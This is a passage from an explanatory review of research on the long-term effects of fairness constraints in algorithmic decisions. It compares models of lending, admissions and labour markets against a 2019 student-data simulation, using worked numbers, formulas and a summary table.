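When the weights were unequal, the best answer with either two or four features was to spend eight hours on the most important one. Participants fell short of this by an average of 2.13 hours with two features and 4.11 hours with four. With four features, 18 of the 24 participants put time into the least important one, where any time was wasted.

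The student data have 23 features with very different weights, so people who had to work out their own response would probably do even worse. If they spread their effort this widely, the two sexes would not cluster so tightly around a few high scorers, and the simulated changes in clustering might be smaller or reversed. People would not have to do this calculation if they could copy a successful classmate or follow advice that named the best change, but Ebrahimi and colleagues offered their participants neither option.

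## Do other studies of fairness interventions over time agree?

Other researchers agree with Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi that a fairness intervention can help a disadvantaged group in the long run or set it back. They disagree about when it helps, mainly because they assume different things about how people respond to acceptance and rejection. Economists had been arguing about these effects since at least the 1990s, and *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* cites work on both sides.

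### Incentives and role models

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled a labour market in which workers decide whether to acquire a skill. Employers can't see the skill directly, so they rely on an imperfect test and on what they believe about each group. Coate and Loury proved that even when two groups start out equally able, affirmative action can leave employers believing, correctly, that one group is less productive.

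Suppose, for example, that a good job pays $10,000 more than a bad one, and that training raises a worker's chance of passing the test for it from 30% to 80%. Training is then worth $5,000. Now suppose the employer must hire from both groups at the same rate but expects few workers in group B to be trained, so it lowers B's pass mark until 90% of untrained and 98% of trained workers pass. Training is then worth only $800 to members of B, so fewer of them train, and the employer has to keep the pass mark low. But if B had previously faced a pass mark so high that only 1% of untrained and 5% of trained workers passed, training would have been worth $400. Lowering the mark to the ordinary level would then raise the value of training to $5,000 and encourage more of them to train.

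Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, call these two outcomes patronising and benign. In their laboratory test of the theory, the benign outcome was easy to reproduce but the patronising one was not, because participants invested more than the theory predicts. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, attribute the extra investment to a "certainty effect", the tendency to overvalue sure outcomes. Preferential treatment may therefore discourage people less than Coate and Loury feared, at least in a laboratory.

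Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi cite Chung's (2000) *Role Models and Arguments for Affirmative Action* for the opposite effect. Advocates of affirmative action argue that when more members of a minority hold desirable positions, others see them and decide to invest in their own skills. In Coate and Loury's model, workers respond to the pass mark and not to one another, so role models cannot affect them.

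### One round of lending

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how one round of lending changes each group's average credit score. They assumed that a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default, and they did not model incentives. They found that equalising approval rates between groups, either for everyone or only for those who would repay, could raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score.

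The reason is easiest to see with numbers from Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, who adapt this model. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A lender who loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will break even at a probability of five sixths. Loans to people between these two probabilities lose money but raise scores on average. A constraint that extends lending into this band helps the disadvantaged group, while one that pushes lending below two thirds lowers the scores of the additional borrowers.

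Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a fairer policy can also leave the lender better off once scores have changed. Their lender minimises (1 − λ) × loss + λ × unfairness, where λ is the weight on fairness. They prove that some positive λ leaves the lender better off at that point than λ = 0 if two conditions hold. The measure of unfairness must be the worse-off group's rejection rate, and lending to a break-even applicant from that group must lead to a lower average loss on that applicant later than rejecting them would. A loan at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the borrower repays, the next loan is profitable, and if the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application.

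They then simulated 500,000 applicants using American credit-score data. When repayment raised an applicant's score by 75 points, for any weight on fairness below about 0.19, some higher weight was better for the lender or the worse-off group and no worse for the other. At 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When unfairness was measured as the gap between the groups, the policy also rejected more white applicants, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness.

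The lender's gain is measured only in the round after scores change, so it leaves out losses on the additional loans in the first round. The simulation also takes 50 points from everyone the lender rejects, whereas Liu and colleagues leave those scores unchanged. With that penalty, a loan is better than rejection for anyone whose chance of repaying is above 44%, instead of two thirds. A gain for the lender is also not always good for borrowers. When Valdrighi and colleagues let scores fall after default but never rise, a lender who cared about accuracy did better by lending more to Black applicants, because those who defaulted became easier to reject correctly.

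### When acceptance encourages or discourages

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, modelled how decisions affect people's qualifications over many rounds. In their model, a person is either qualified or not, and their chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now, which group they belong to and whether they were just accepted or rejected. Acceptance may make people complacent, which Zhang and colleagues call "lack of motivation", or give them resources and confidence, which they call a "leg-up".

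They proved that this difference can determine whether a constraint works. Suppose that equally qualified people have the same spread of scores in both groups, that the groups respond differently to decisions, and that the process can settle at only one point. Demographic parity and equal acceptance rates among the qualified then narrow the long-run gap if the leg-up dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged if lack of motivation does. Either constraint lowers the acceptance threshold for the group that is behind, so acceptance affects more of its members, for better or worse.

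If the groups would have become equally qualified anyway, the same constraints can do harm. Zhang and colleagues proved that the constraints then make the groups unequal whenever equally qualified people from different groups have different spreads of scores. They also used the COMPAS records to simulate decisions about whether to jail someone. They tried 125 patterns of response in which jail made later offending less likely, and in 29% of them the reoffending rate kept oscillating instead of settling. In those cases, a single round could show the rate rising or falling.

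The responses in this model stay fixed, so a rejected person is no more likely to improve when more of their peers succeed. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, let a group's response depend on how many of its members the institution selects, which better allows for the effect of role models. They found that an institution can meet demographic parity in two ways. The college in the earlier example, with 60 qualified city applicants and 30 qualified rural ones, could admit 30 from each group, turning away qualified city applicants, or 60 from each, taking unqualified rural ones. If the groups are the same size, it admits 60 from each when the benefit from a qualified student is at least as large as the loss from an unqualified one. Mouzannar and colleagues proved that parity can equalize groups that would otherwise have stayed unequal,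 but that both may end up less qualified than before.

### Copying within separate groups

*Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) comes closest to the 2019 paper's idea of imitation. In its running example, a bank lends to several isolated communities. People decide whether to become qualified for a loan by seeing how their neighbours fare and copying strategies that are successful and common. After each round, the bank retrains its classifier on the whole population.

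If s is the share of a community that is qualified, and W₁ and W₀ are the average success of qualified and unqualified people, the share in the next round is

s′ = sW₁ / (sW₁ + (1 − s)W₀).

Rearranging this gives

s′/(1 − s′) = (W₁/W₀) × s/(1 − s).

The left side is the odds that a member of the community is qualified. W₁/W₀ is the same in every community, so imitation multiplies every community's odds by the same number, and the ratio between two communities' odds never changes. Suppose 60% of one community and 20% of another are qualified, which gives odds of 1.5 and 0.25. If qualified people do 1.2 times as well as unqualified people, the shares rise to about 64% and 23%, but the first community's odds are still six times the second's.

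The gap can therefore close only if everyone eventually becomes qualified or nobody does. Raab and Liu show that the process can instead stop when only some people are qualified. As more people qualify, the bank lowers its cut-off and approves more unqualified applicants, until qualified people no longer do better than unqualified ones. The bank satisfies equality of odds throughout, because it uses one cut-off for everyone and equally qualified people have the same spread of scores in each community.

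In Raab and Liu's main simulation, demographic parity led to Coate and Loury's patronising outcome. Separate profit-maximising cut-offs for each community closed the gap, as did a policy that adjusted the cut-offs slightly in response to the remaining gap. Parity may have failed partly because of the payoffs they chose, which gave an unqualified person who got a loan a success of 5.5 and a qualified borrower only 1.0. The result about persistence does not depend on those numbers, but it does require the communities to be completely isolated, which Raab and Liu consider their weakest assumption. They expect that even a little copying between groups would eventually make the groups equal.

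That matters for the 2019 simulation, where students can copy only their own sex even though boys and girls share a school. If Raab and Liu are right, much of the simulated segregation could disappear once a few students copied someone of the other sex. Imitation also spreads more easily in the 2019 simulation, where one high scorer is enough to change a whole group. In Raab and Liu's communities, a rare strategy spreads slowly because there are few people to copy it from.

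### Who counts as a role model

Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, model role models who affect whether people apply, and not how qualified they are. Several colleges, ranked in the same order by every applicant, choose in turn from one pool. Each wants high scores but also wants the minority's share of its admissions to be close to a target. In the simplest version, the minority's share of applicants grows whenever its share of admissions is higher:

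new share = old share + η × (share of admissions − share of applicants),

where η sets the speed. If both groups have the same spread of scores, Puranik and colleagues proved that the applicant pool reaches the target as long as the colleges give fairness any weight at all and η shrinks at a suitable rate.

The outcome can reverse if only the highest-scoring students at each college inspire others to apply. Take 100 applicants, 25 of them from the minority, with the same spread of scores in both groups. The top college admits ten and favours the minority, so it takes four minority and six majority applicants. That is the top 16% of the minority but only the top 8% of the majority, so six of the remaining majority applicants outscore every remaining minority applicant. If the next college admits two minority and three majority students, its top scorers will all be from the majority. The minority's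 share of role models across the two colleges is then below its 25% share of applicants, and fewer minority students apply next time.

Puranik and colleagues simulated three colleges that aimed to raise the minority's share from 25% to 40%, and counted the top half of each college's students as role models. The share fell steadily, but recovered to near the target when a central coordinator made all the admissions decisions together. When they used American law school records to set different score distributions for white and non-white applicants, the colleges had to give fairness more weight to reach their target under the simple feedback rule.

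This complicates the hopeful part of the 2019 explanation, in which the people a generous model accepts become examples for their group. Whether they do depends on whom others notice. Puranik and colleagues rank role models by their scores on admission, which they admit are often a poor guide to later success. Better support after admission could therefore help more students become role models.

### Gaps that begin by chance

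The groups in these last two models start with different qualifications or different numbers of applicants. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) begins with two identical groups. People are either high or low achievers, and a college treats the groups alike and admits high achievers first. Those who attend become or remain high achievers with probability p, while those who don't are much less likely to be high achievers in the next generation.

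Pokharel and colleagues proved that the groups are equal on average in the long run, with a share αp of high achievers in each, where α is the fraction of the population that the college can admit. Chance still creates gaps between the groups from time to time, especially when they are small. In simulations with about 100 people per group and college places for 10% of the population, the widest gap over 100 generations was typically about half what it would be if every high achiever came from one group. The gap then closed, but it took longer when college produced high achievers more reliably.

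The gap becomes permanent if the group that happens to be ahead gains a small advantage from being ahead, such as better contacts. Pokharel and colleagues add ε to the chance that a member of the leading group becomes a high achiever without college. If ε is at least

2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α),

the other group eventually has no high achievers at all. With places for 30% of people and p = 0.9, that threshold is 0.15, but in one simulation an ε of 0.03 was enough for a lasting gap. These are results about invented populations, and the authors used no real data.

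Effort in the 2019 paper depends on what others in the group have already achieved, so it could produce a similar advantage over repeated rounds. If Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi recalculated the rankings after each round, a group that got ahead by luck might find further progress easier.

### What the 2019 paper adds

| Study | What can change after a decision | Rounds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
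| Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi | Each student's mutable features | One | Simulation on student records |
| Coate and Loury | Workers' decisions to train | Until beliefs and skills match | Proof |
| Liu and colleagues | Credit scores | One | Proof, credit data |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Credit scores | One | Proof, simulation on credit data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each group's qualification rate | Many | Proof, simulation on credit and criminal records |
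| Mouzannar and colleagues | Each group's qualification rate | Many | Proof |
| Raab and Liu | Each group's qualification rate | Many | Proof, simulation on invented data |
| Puranik and colleagues | Each group's share of applicants | Many | Proof, simulation on invented and law-school data |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Each group's share of high achievers | Many | Proof, simulation on invented data |

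Most of the other researchers reduce a person to a score or a yes-or-no label. They can work out whether a group becomes more qualified, but not whether women start collecting certificates while men study longer. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi can detect such differences because the students in their model choose among sets of features. They also estimate from data how hard each change is for each group. Zhang and colleagues also allow groups to respond differently, but an analyst has to supply the probabilities.

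Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi don't show where the process ends, because they prove nothing about equilibrium and simulate only one round, with no retraining. Raab and Liu's lasting gap arises because the bank keeps updating its cut-off, and a single step would not show the oscillations that Zhang and colleagues found. The extra clustering that Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi saw at high welfare floors might therefore grow, fade or reverse in later rounds.

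None of the other studies tests that result directly. They measure gaps in scores, qualifications or numbers rather than clustering. Closing those gaps doesn't rule out clustering, because two groups can be equally qualified in different ways. When these researchers use real records, they take the starting point from them and use a formula to calculate what people do next. Puranik and colleagues point out that learning how applicants really respond would take carefully designed long-term experiments, and that nobody yet has the data.
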